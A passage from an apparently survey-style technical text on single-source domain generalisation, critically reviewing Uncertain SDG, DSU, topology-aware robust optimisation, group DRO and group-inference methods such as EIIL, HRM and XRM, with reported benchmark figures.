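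### Softened labels

A second auxiliary network takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and computes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $\tau$. The first two define a Beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, and the method draws a mixing weight $\lambda$ from it. The third, $\tau$, is the probability of label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's weight from the true class to all the others equally. The method then mixes the original example with its noisy version:

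$$\bar h=\lambda h+(1-\lambda)h^+,\qquad \bar y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)\tilde y$$

Here $y$ is the original label and $\tilde y$ is the smoothed one (or $y$ if there is no smoothing). With ten classes and smoothing that leaves 0.9 on the true class, each of the nine others gets $0.1/9\approx0.0111$. At $\lambda=0.7$, the true class gets $0.7\cdot1+0.3\cdot0.9=0.97$ and each other class gets $0.3\cdot0.0111\approx0.0033$.

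Substituting the definition of $h^+$ shows that the mixed features are $h+(1-\lambda)\,\text{Softplus}(e)$. Mixing only shrinks the noise and the smoothing by the same proportion, in this case to 30% of their size. The feature in the earlier example would move from 2 to 2.49 instead of 3.62. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a larger shift and a softer label.

Ordinary Mixup blends two different images and their labels, so a blend of a 3 and an 8 has a label split between the two classes. Uncertain SDG blends an image only with its own noisy version. If the noise makes the features of a 3 resemble those of an 8, the label in the example still has 0.97 on "3" and only 0.0033 on "8", the same as on "1". Softening the label therefore reduces the penalty for a model that is slightly unsure, but does little to correct a label that no longer fits. The labels also change little in practice. Qiao and Peng's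 plot of the mixed labels on MNIST covers only values from 0.90 to 1.00 for the true class.

### Training the parts together

The classifier and both auxiliary networks learn in one loop, which reuses M-ADA's trial step on the source. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Take a trial gradient step on the source images.
2. Train the first auxiliary network to make its noise harder for the classifier, using the objective above.
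3. Draw the noise and the mixed labels $K$ times ($K=15$ for digits), and measure the loss of the stepped classifier on each draw.
4. Update the classifier and both auxiliary networks to lower the average of these losses.

The second and fourth parts push the first auxiliary network in opposite directions. Leaving the network out of the fourth part lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on Digits and 0.6 on CIFAR-10-C, possibly because too much noise then accumulated.

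Qiao and Peng call the loop Bayesian meta-learning. They say the learned noise approximates a posterior, the distribution of altered features given the image and the network, which is too hard to compute directly. A standard method would add a penalty for departing from a fixed Gaussian. In the published conference version, *Uncertainty Guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2021), they explain that this penalty could restrict the noise too much, and they rely on the adversarial objective instead. But that objective only raises the loss and limits the distance in feature space, with no term that compares the noise with the posterior. "Adversarially learned noise" therefore describes the method at least as well as "Bayesian meta-learning".

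### Where the accuracy comes from

Uncertain SDG has a higher average on Digits than M-ADA (accuracy in %):

| Target | M-ADA | Uncertain SDG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 42.55 | 43.32 | +0.77 |
| MNIST-M | 67.94 | 67.38 | −0.56 |
| SYN | 48.95 | 57.14 | +8.19 |
| USPS | 78.53 | 77.39 | −1.14 |
| Average | 59.49 | 61.31 | +1.82 |

Almost the whole gain comes from SYN. The average over the other three targets is 0.3 points lower than M-ADA's. Neither paper explains why SYN benefits so much, and a result that depends on one target in four is weak evidence of better generalisation overall.

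The reductions in training time and model size are clearer. Uncertain SDG trains in 16.4 minutes, compared with 23.7 for M-ADA, and has 5.27 million parameters instead of 7.02 million. The classifier accounts for 4.54 million in both, so Uncertain SDG's auxiliary networks add about 0.7 million, while M-ADA's auto-encoder adds about 2.5 million.

On SYNTHIA, the method beat M-ADA on 24 of the 30 combinations of source and target, usually by a small margin. Average mIoU rose from 22.33% to 23.47% with the highway at dawn as the source, from 29.00% to 30.39% with fog, and from 37.47% to 37.83% with spring. With fog as the source, the method also beat ERM on the New York-like city in fog (36.21%), where M-ADA had done worse than ERM. Fine-tuning on seven labelled target images per digit class gave an average of 80.13%, barely above M-ADA's 79.52%.

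The CIFAR-10-C tables in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* have no row for Uncertain SDG, but the conference paper reports results for 15 corruptions and two networks. With AllConv, ERM scored 69.2%, M-ADA 75.9% and Uncertain SDG 79.6%. With a wide residual network, they scored 73.1%, 80.2% and 83.4%. M-ADA's 65.59% on the same benchmark is not comparable with these figures, because it covers 19 corruptions at the highest severity and comes from a different network. The gains were largest on noise, and accuracy fell slightly on brightness and contrast, as it did for GUD and M-ADA. Softplus can't be the main cause of these drops, because the other two methods don't use it, though the noise it produces can only raise features and so may imitate fading poorly.

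Qiao and Peng also removed or replaced one component at a time. The table gives average accuracy on Digits and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity:

| Version | Digits | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| Standard Gaussian noise, nothing learned | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Learned shift without random draws | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| Learned spread, mean fixed at zero | 60.5 | 69.1 |
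| No label mixing | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| Label mixing with a fixed random distribution | 60.9 | 69.4 |
| No meta-learning | 60.9 | 68.7 |
| No adversarial objective | 51.8 | 60.0 |

Removing the adversarial objective lowers performance by 9.5 points on Digits and 10.2 on CIFAR-10-C, far more than removing any other component. Without it, the first auxiliary network learns only to lower the classifier's loss, which favours harmless noise. That would explain why this version does worse on CIFAR-10-C than one whose noise isn't learned.

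The random draws, which give the method its name, add 1.6 points on Digits and 3.2 on CIFAR-10-C compared with a learned shift that is the same every time. Label mixing adds 0.7 and 2.8 points, though a fixed mixing distribution also gives most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. The full method's standard deviation is 0.73 points on Digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-10-C, so the gain from label mixing on Digits is about as large as the variation between runs.

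Qiao and Peng chose $K=15$ and $\beta=1$ because these values gave the best average accuracy on the four digit targets. Accuracy falls sharply at $\beta=10$. By tuning on the targets, they reached 61.3% with the help of information that a real single-source learner would not have.

### Text and speech

Because the method adds noise to features, it does not require knowledge of what a realistic change to the input looks like. It can therefore be applied to product reviews, for which rotation and colour changes make no sense. Qiao and Peng tested this on Amazon Reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones and the domains are books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The input is 5,000 numbers based on single words and word pairs, and the classifier has two hidden layers of 50 units.

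Qiao and Peng trained on each product category and tested on the other three. Uncertain SDG beat ERM on 10 of the 12 pairs and averaged 77.6% over all 12, compared with 76.6% for M-ADA and 76.1% for ERM. The largest gain was from 63.6% to 67.1%, when training on books and testing on electronics. Uncertain SDG did slightly worse than ERM when training on DVDs and testing on electronics, and the reverse. Qiao and Peng suggest that these two categories are so similar that a large simulated shift reduces accuracy, much as GUD's training did on USPS.

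The speech test used Google Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of 30 command words. Models were trained on clean recordings and tested on recordings altered in five ways: changed volume, changed pitch, added background noise, stretching and a shift in time. Uncertain SDG was the most accurate on all five, averaging 72.4% against 71.4% for M-ADA and 70.5% for ERM. However, the network received each recording as a 32×32 image of its frequencies over time, so the task was close to image classification, and the shifts were synthetic. The review experiment is better evidence that the method works beyond images, because its domains differ naturally.

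### Random feature statistics

Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the variation among the training images, rather than an auxiliary network, to decide how much noise each feature should get. Their method, DSU, works on channels. A channel is the grid of numbers that one convolutional filter produces for an image. The grid's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ tend to reflect style, such as colour, texture and contrast.

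For each channel, DSU measures how much $m$ and $s$ vary between the images in the current batch. Call these spreads $\Sigma_m$ and $\Sigma_s$. It then draws two numbers, $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_s$, from a standard Gaussian and gives the channel a new mean and standard deviation:

$$h'=(s+\epsilon_s\Sigma_s)\,\frac{h-m}{s}+(m+\epsilon_m\Sigma_m)$$

Suppose a channel's means for four images are 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their standard deviation is 0.71, so a draw of $\epsilon_m=1$ moves a mean of 2 to 2.71. In another channel with means of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1, the same draw moves it only to 2.07. DSU rescales and shifts every position in a channel by the same amounts, which largely preserves the layout of the image. It has no trainable parameters and is applied only during training. *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the same sampling rule.

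With a single source, this rule adds little noise to features that barely vary within that source. All MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so a channel that responds mainly to background colour will hardly vary within a batch and will receive hardly any noise. DSU can push a mean beyond the range in the source, because a Gaussian is unbounded, but it mostly exaggerates differences that the source already contains. When a batch includes photographs, cartoons and sketches, those differences include changes of style. DSU's gain on PACS, from 79.0% to 84.1%, comes from training on three styles at once, so it is not a single-source result.

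However, DSU did well in several tests with one source. A segmentation network trained on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested on photographs of real streets improved from 37.0% to 43.1% mIoU. In person re-identification (finding the same person in images from different cameras), mean average precision, which scores the ranking of the matches, rose from 25.8% to 32.0% in one direction between two datasets and from 26.7% to 32.4% in the other. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to a large collection of photographs. Mean corruption error, here measured relative to the older network AlexNet, fell from 76.2% to 73.4%.

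The video-game experiment also shows that the amount of noise matters. Standard Gaussian noise raised mIoU from 37.0% to 38.2%, and the best of four fixed noise levels reached 40.1%. Using the batch to set the amount gave 43.1% when each channel had its own amount, but 39.3% when all channels shared one. Li and colleagues and Qiao and Peng thus agree that noise fitted to each feature works better than noise of arbitrary size. Their experiments share no single-source benchmark, so they do not show whether learned noise or batch-based noise is better.

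An independent comparison is less favourable to DSU. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, tested nine ways of altering features in the same small object detector, with the same training settings. They trained on ordinary photographs and tested on clip art, watercolours and another photograph collection. DSU raised the average detection score from 6.20% to 7.57%. Nearly all of the gain came from watercolours, where the score rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

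In a second experiment, Benelmostafa and Baroud trained on images taken in clear weather and tested on snow, rain and fog. DSU averaged 45.87%, below the 47.07% of ordinary training. It had the best score on snow but fell below ordinary training by 2.7 points on rain and 4.7 on fog. Only two of the nine methods beat ordinary training on average, and both alter the frequency content of the features. One of them is Benelmostafa and Baroud's own, and they describe its lead over the other as small. Randomising feature statistics can therefore help when the style changes but hurt when the weather changes, and a learner with only source data cannot directly tell which change it will face.

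### Noise in training and warnings in use

In Uncertain SDG and DSU, "uncertainty" mainly refers to random noise that widens the range of training examples, whereas in safety-critical applications it usually refers to a warning that a prediction may be wrong. (DRO uses the term in a third way, since its uncertainty set is a range of distributions.) The first two meanings are easy to confuse because the papers on Uncertain SDG use the second to motivate the method. Their example is a self-driving car in an unknown environment, which needs an estimate of how reliable its predictions are. Training with noise may improve those predictions without providing such an estimate.

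Randomness in the network's weights relates more directly to warnings. In *A Bit More Bayesian*, Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) learn a distribution over weights for domain generalisation. Such a network can classify an image several times with different weights, and disagreement between the answers suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

Qiao and Peng do offer a warning of their own, at the level of whole domains. Their domain uncertainty score compares the noise spread that the auxiliary network computes for a target $\mathcal T$ with the spread it computes for the source $\mathcal S$:

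$$\left|\frac{\sigma(\mathcal T)-\sigma(\mathcal S)}{\sigma(\mathcal S)}\right|$$

If the spread is 0.5 on the source and either 0.6 or 0.4 on the target, the score is 20%. The calculation requires unlabelled target images, so it can flag a new domain only after data from that domain arrive.

Qiao and Peng compared this score with the variation in a Bayesian network's outputs over 30 repeated predictions. They report that the two measures agree across the four digit targets and the five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C. According to *Uncertainty Guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains*, their score takes 0.13 milliseconds per batch on Digits, compared with 3.95 for the Bayesian measure.

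Agreement with the Bayesian estimate is indirect evidence, because that estimate may also be wrong on unfamiliar data. The auxiliary network is trained only on source images, so its output for a photograph of a house number is an extrapolation. A single score for a whole domain also cannot identify which images the classifier gets wrong.

Standard tests of calibration and error detection would address this more directly. A calibration test checks whether confidence matches accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An error-detection test checks whether wrong predictions tend to receive lower confidence than correct ones. Neither of the two papers on Uncertain SDG reports either test on a target domain, nor does Li and colleagues' paper on DSU. The digit targets all have labels, so both tests would require no new data.

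Softened labels cannot replace such tests. They discourage a confidence of 1 on altered source images, but a classifier that is right on only 43% of SVHN images could still give every prediction a confidence of 0.97.

Calibrating a model for an unseen domain is especially hard with only one source domain. When the target is known, a common approach gives more weight to source examples that are more probable in the target. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that these weights can vary enormously if the source and target do not overlap, which can lead to large calibration errors. Its methods need no target data, but they use additional calibration domains and work well when at least one of these is close to the target. Simulated domains might serve as calibration domains, but only if they resemble the target.

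A model can also be well calibrated on the source domain and still rely on the wrong features. A classifier that recognises elephants by their grey skin can be perfectly calibrated on photographs but fail on sketches. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves, for linear models with unlimited data, that calibration across multiple domains rules out reliance on such features, but a single-source learner can check calibration on only one domain.

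## Topology-aware robust optimisation over groups in the training data

Widening DRO's uncertainty set to cover more shifts also adds implausible distributions. Qiao and Peng (2023), in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that training for these distributions makes a model too pessimistic and lowers its confidence. They also point out that when DRO takes the worst case over parts of the training data, the part with the highest loss may be largely unrelated to the test domains.

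Topology-aware robust optimisation (TRO) divides the training data into labelled groups, such as one US state's temperature records or the satellite images of one flood. It then weights each group by its loss and its position in a graph of all the groups, without creating new images or features.

### Group DRO

TRO builds on group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks. Suppose the training data consist of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

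$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g\;:\;q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}$$

The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With losses of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.7, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the first group. The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

A mixture only changes the proportions of the groups. If one group contains photographs and another sketches, a mixture contains some of each but no images halfway between the two. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the groups. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes group DRO as optimal for an unknown target inside this hull, which makes group DRO a method of interpolation.

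For each training example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the group weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network with a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

One of the test datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of birds that Sagawa and colleagues pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 appear on land. A network can therefore do well on average by relying on the background. ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

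Group DRO does not fix this reliably without strong regularisation. A large network can fit all its training images, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the worst-case objective with nothing to improve. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and gender is the misleading clue, ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, neither method could fit every image, so the training objective affected which errors remained. Worst-group accuracy was then 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. On Waterbirds, with the same kind of penalty, it was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO.

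Giving rare groups a larger fixed weight is simpler, and it worked nearly as well on those two datasets. But some groups are harder to fit than others, and you can't tell which from their size alone. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that may agree or contradict each other, fixed weights gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

### A graph of groups

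Qiao and Peng represent each group as a node and connect groups that are close together. For temperature records, the graph can come from a map, with an edge between any two states that share a border. When no such information exists, TRO estimates distances from the training data in three steps:

1. It trains a network by ERM and measures the similarity of every two examples by their features $f(x)$, as $\exp(-\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$.
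2. It converts the similarities into the step probabilities of a random walk that mostly moves between similar examples. For each example and each group, it computes the probability that a walk of $t$ steps from the example ends in the group, divided by the group's size.
3. It compares two groups by how these values change as $t$ doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and so on, and adds up the absolute differences.

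If two floods have similar features, a walk from almost any image is about as likely to end in one as in the other, so the distance between them is small. This distance behaves like the Earth Mover's Distance but takes much less computation. The Earth Mover's Distance is a form of Wasserstein distance that weights the mass moved by the distance it moves, instead of by half the square of that distance.

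These distances do not determine which groups the graph should connect. If every two groups were connected, the direct edge would always be a shortest path, because the distances obey the triangle inequality, so no group would have to lie between two others. TRO must therefore leave out some edges, but Qiao and Peng give no rule for choosing which ones.

They next compute each group's betweenness centrality, which measures how often the group lies on a shortest path between two others:

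$$c_e=\sum_{s,t}\frac{\sigma(s,t\mid e)}{\sigma(s,t)}$$

Here $\sigma(s,t)$ is the number of shortest paths between groups $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma(s,t\mid e)$ is the number of these that pass through group $e$. The prior weight of group $e$ is $p_e=\exp(c_e)/\sum_j\exp(c_j)$, where $j$ runs over all training groups.

For example, suppose groups A, B and C form a chain in that order. Only the path from A to C passes through another group, B, so the centralities are 0, 1 and 0, and the prior weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. On PACS with cartoons as the target, TRO found such a chain, with art paintings between photographs and sketches.

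In the version based on known adjacency, centrality counts only paths from a training group to a test group. Suppose an unseen group D lies next to C. The path from A to D passes through B and C, and the path from B to D passes through C, so the centralities of A, B and C become 0, 1 and 2. The prior now gives C the most weight, 0.67, because C connects the training data to the target. Although the method trains on no data from D, this calculation requires D's position in the graph, which a learner preparing for an unknown target would lack.

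The distance-based version uses only the training groups. It assumes that groups in the middle of the training data also matter most for unseen groups. In the example, it gives C a prior of only 0.21, although C is next to the target.

The exponential can also make the prior very uneven when there are many groups. If the path counts entered the formula unscaled, the two middle groups in a chain of 24 would together get 88% of the prior weight.

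### Balancing the prior against the loss

TRO then looks for the worst mixture that stays close to the prior. As in GUD, a penalty replaces the hard constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_e q_e\,L_e(\theta)-\lambda\lVert q-p\rVert_2^2$$

where $L_e(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $e$ and the weights $q$ again sum to 1. As long as no weight reaches zero, the maximum is at

$$q_e=p_e+\frac{L_e-\bar L}{2\lambda}$$

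with $\bar L$ the plain average of the group losses. A group's weight thus rises above its prior if its loss is above average.

In an example with three groups, the prior is $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, the losses are $(1.0, 0.6, 0.5)$ and $\lambda=1$. The average loss is 0.7, so the weights change by $(0.15, -0.05, -0.10)$ and become $(0.35, 0.45, 0.20)$. The first group has the highest loss, but the second keeps the largest weight because of its central position. Group DRO would put all the weight on the first group. TRO does the same at $\lambda=0.1$, while at $\lambda=10$ the weights are $(0.215, 0.495, 0.29)$, almost equal to the prior.

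In practice, TRO alternates a gradient step that lowers the loss over $\theta$ with one that raises the objective over $q$, rather than solving for $q$ exactly. After each step on $q$, it moves the weights back to valid proportions. Qiao and Peng prove convergence rates for this procedure with both convex and non-convex losses. These rates describe how quickly training approaches a solution of the TRO objective, not how well that solution works on unseen groups.

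### Results on synthetic data, temperatures and floods

The first test uses DG-15, a synthetic two-class problem with 15 groups of 100 points, in which neighbouring groups have similar class boundaries. With six connected groups for training and the other nine for testing, accuracy was 58.00% for ERM, 43.22% for group DRO and 67.89% for TRO with distances estimated from the data. Group DRO, which did worse than guessing, gave its highest weight to the training group furthest from the test groups, while TRO favoured three groups that connect to them. On DG-60, a larger version with six training groups out of 60, ERM scored 76.02% and TRO 90.72%.

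These datasets suit TRO well, because their builders made nearby groups alike. TPT-48 is a more natural test. It contains monthly average temperatures for the 48 contiguous US states from 2008 to 2019, and the task is to predict six months from the previous six. With the 24 northern states as training groups and the 24 southern states as test groups, the mean squared errors were as follows (lower is better):

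| Method | One border away | Two borders away | Further away | All southern states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.084 | 1.265 | 1.975 | 1.426 |
| Prior weights alone | 1.320 | 1.604 | 2.635 | 1.829 |
| REx | 0.487 | 0.944 | 2.266 | 1.194 |
| Group DRO | 0.931 | 1.170 | 2.027 | 1.356 |
| TRO, known adjacency | 0.889 | 0.991 | 1.678 | 1.177 |
| TRO, estimated distances | 0.855 | 0.950 | 1.604 | 1.129 |

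Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences between the training groups' losses. It was clearly the best method on states that border the training region but did worse than ERM on the most distant ones. TRO's advantage was in the distant states, where its error was 19% lower than ERM's. Training on eastern states and testing on western ones gave a similar overall result, with errors of 1.716 for ERM, 1.684 for group DRO and 1.458 for TRO.

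TRO worked slightly better with the estimated distances than with the map, even though the map shows where the test states are. This may mean that feature distances describe climate better than borders do. The result also weakens the explanation that TRO succeeds by favouring the groups that lead towards the target, since the distance version uses no information about the target.

Most surprisingly, fixing the weights at the prior (second row), which is what TRO does as $\lambda$ becomes very large, raised the error from ERM's 1.426 to 1.829. Qiao and Peng infer that a model needs both the worst groups and the central ones. Alternatively, the penalty may help mainly by stopping the weights from collapsing onto one group, in which case equal prior weights might work just as well. The comparison doesn't include a version of TRO with equal prior weights, which would have tested this.

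Sen1Floods11 has 4,831 satellite images of 11 floods, and the task is to mark the flooded areas. Qiao and Peng trained on ten floods and tested on the one in Bolivia. Averaged over three runs, intersection over union was 0.430 for ERM, 0.433 for group DRO and 0.450 for TRO. TRO's gain is small and was measured on only one flood.

They also argue that the graph is consistent with what is known about floods. The two most central events, in India and Nigeria, followed heavy rainfall, the most common cause of floods, whereas the two least central, in Ghana and Cambodia, had rarer causes such as a dam collapse. They offer this as a possible explanation, but explanations like this are easy to find after seeing the graph.

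The best $\lambda$ on this dataset was 0.01. At that value, the exact solution puts all the weight on the worst group whenever its loss exceeds every other group's by more than 0.04, which would make TRO nearly identical to group DRO. TRO's weights may stay more even during training because they move in small steps, so part of its lead over group DRO could come from the step size instead of the graph. The score was also stable over a wide range of $\lambda$, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on how closely the weights follow the prior.

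The appendix adds three image benchmarks from DomainBed, the test suite introduced with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Each has four domains, and the models train on three of them (average accuracy in %):

| Method | PACS | Terra | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 47.2 | 77.4 |
| Group DRO | 84.1 | 47.0 | 77.2 |
| TRO | 86.5 | 49.0 | 77.2 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 86.0 | 49.3 | 78.7 |

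Terra contains pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. On PACS, TRO scored 0.8 points higher than ERM, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5. Most of the gain comes from cartoons, where accuracy rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, while on sketches it fell from 79.1% to 78.2%. Qiao and Peng took the other methods' scores from the earlier study, so small gaps between methods could also reflect differences in set-up.

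They suggest that the VLCS domains are so similar that all the groups have the same centrality. TRO then has equal prior weights and becomes a compromise between ERM and group DRO. On VLCS, its accuracy equals group DRO's and is slightly below ERM's. This is the closest the paper comes to testing equal weights, but no method gains much on this dataset.

Qiao and Peng chose their settings using validation data from the training groups only. Because they did not tune on the targets, their experiments are stricter in this respect than several described earlier.

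### The generalisation bound

Qiao and Peng also state an upper bound on the loss for an unseen group with distribution $P$. If no loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(f)\le \hat R_\Lambda(f,q)+2\,\mathfrak R(\Lambda)+B\,\mathcal D(P\,\|\,P_\Lambda)+B\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{|\Lambda|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_P(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ on the unseen group, and $\Lambda$ is the set of group weights the method allows. The term $\hat R_\Lambda$ is the measured loss on a mixture of training groups, and $\mathfrak R(\Lambda)$ measures how easily the models can fit random labels. The distance between the unseen group and the training mixture is $\mathcal D(P\,\|\,P_\Lambda)$. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The appendix proves the two convergence results but not this bound.

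The bound is useful only if its distance term is small. Qiao and Peng say that the prior keeps the risk tightly bounded as long as the target $P$ lies in the convex hull of the training groups. In that case, some mixture of the groups matches the target exactly, so the distance for that mixture is zero. But TRO picks its weights by loss and centrality, and neither measures the distance to an unseen target. Keeping the weights near the prior can shrink the terms for model complexity and sampling, but it can also exclude the mixture that matches the target.

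Many of the test groups are probably outside the hull. No mixture of photographs, art paintings and sketches is a collection of cartoons, and southern states probably have sequences of warm winter months that no northern state has recorded. The condition for the bound therefore seems to fail in the experiments meant to support it. TRO's lower error in those experiments is an empirical result that the theory doesn't explain.

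The last term is also a problem if $m$ is the number of training groups, as it is elsewhere in the paper. With three groups and $\delta=0.05$, the term is at least $0.71B$, so the bound cannot guarantee a loss below 71% of the maximum. With 24 groups, the term is still at least $0.25B$. If $m$ is meant to be the number of training examples, the term is small.

### One undivided source domain

With a single group, TRO reduces to ERM. The group's weight and prior are both 1, so the penalty is zero and the objective is the average source loss. TRO therefore needs a source with several groups, and someone has to supply the group labels. The northern states can count as one domain with 24 parts or as 24 domains, but in either case the training data identify each record's state. On PACS, TRO had three labelled styles, so that result is for multi-source domain generalisation.

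Groups can still help within what most people would call one domain, provided the misleading feature sometimes fails to predict the label. If a collection of elephant photographs includes a few animals covered in red mud, putting them in a separate group penalises a model for relying on grey skin. Regrouping can't help if every elephant in the collection is grey, nor can it help with MNIST, whose digits all have black backgrounds.

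Simulated domains could serve as additional training groups. TRO would then set a weight for each one, whereas M-ADA weights them all equally. Qiao and Peng did not test this combination.

### Inferring the groups

When the groups are unlabelled, an algorithm can try to infer them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, give an example of why this might work. Suppose that in two collections of pet photographs, 90% of the cats are near water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The background predicts the species equally well in both, so comparing the collections gives no reason to ignore it. But if an algorithm separates the usual 90% from the unusual 10%, the same background predicts opposite species in the two parts. The same split is possible with only one collection.

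One way to find such a split is to look for the mistakes of an ordinary model. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) first train a reference model by ERM, then divide the training examples into two groups so that the same reference-model output goes with different labels in each. If the reference model relies on backgrounds, it classifies most birds over water as waterbirds, and EIIL can put the real waterbirds among them in one group and the landbirds in the other. A second model then trains on the two groups with group DRO or another method that uses group labels.

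On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments, a toxicity-detection dataset of online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true groups. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) applies EIIL to a single training environment of coloured digits and reports that the inferred groups make invariant learning possible there too.

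EIIL requires a reference model that uses the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by changing the share of wrong labels. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the reference model used colour and EIIL worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the reference model used shape. ERM then did well, but EIIL failed because it built its groups around shape and so trained the second model not to rely on shape, the reliable feature.

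Liu and colleagues' heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) avoids a fixed reference model by alternating between two steps. It first sorts the examples into clusters, each with its own model of how the features predict the label. With house prices, for example, price might rise steeply with size in one cluster and less steeply in another. It then selects the features whose relation to the label is stable across the clusters. HRM repeats the clustering with only the rejected features, since these should separate the groups more clearly.

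In a simulation where 95% of the data came from one environment and 5% from another, the largest error over ten test environments was 0.608 for ERM, 0.577 for a single round of HRM and 0.465 for the full method. A test on house sales in King County, Washington, is closer to the single-source problem, because the models trained only on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and predicted the prices of newer ones. Across this and two other real datasets, HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments. DRO over a Wasserstein ball sometimes did worse than ERM, which Liu and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism.

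HRM selects from the raw input variables, which makes sense for variables such as the size or age of a house but not for single pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the approach to features derived from a neural network. Liu and colleagues also have no proof that their clustering converges.

Methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes are also hard to tune, because they often have to stop the model's training before it memorises the exceptions. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, report that earlier group-discovery methods reach 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with exact stopping and 68% without it. Finding the right stopping point takes validation data with the human group labels that these methods were supposed to replace.

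Their alternative, XRM, trains two networks on different halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM often changes the training label to match that prediction. With two classes and 90% confidence, it does so with probability 0.8. These changes make both networks rely increasingly on the misleading clue. After training, XRM puts the examples that either network gets wrong in one group and the rest in the other. It chooses its settings by counting changed labels, which requires no group labels.

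Group DRO averaged 78.1% worst-group accuracy over seven datasets with XRM's groups, compared with 70.1% with human labels. The lead comes from one dataset of coloured digits, where XRM's groups scored 69.7% and human labels scored 10.1%. On the other six, XRM roughly matches human labels, averaging 79.5% against 80.1%. The XRM runs needed human group labels only to compute the test scores.

With only two inferred groups, however, TRO's graph would have no effect. No group can lie between two others, so both centralities are zero and the prior weights are equal. XRM can produce more groups by splitting each class separately, which gives four on Waterbirds.

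Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, no method can identify the stable features from pooled inputs and labels alone. They describe two datasets of coloured digits, each made from two environments of equal size. In the first, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. After pooling, shape agrees 75% of the time and colour 85% in both datasets. Each combination of shape, colour and label is also as common in one dataset as in the other, so only the environment labels show which feature is stable.

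They then tested models on a new domain where the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time (accuracy in %):

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features whose relation to the label differs between environments. It does well on both datasets because it has the environment labels. EIIL assumes that the feature ERM prefers is the misleading one, which is right for the first dataset and wrong for the second. XRM makes a similar assumption, so it has the same problem even though it doesn't need human labels for tuning.

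Lin and colleagues propose using extra information that is often easy to collect, such as the time or place of a recording. Their method learns to assign examples to groups from this information alone, choosing the groups that most clearly expose unstable features. They also derive conditions on the extra information under which the method finds the stable features. Hospital scans often come with a date and a scanner model that could serve this purpose, but the MNIST images in the Digits benchmark come only with labels.

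## Random and hand-designed image transformations

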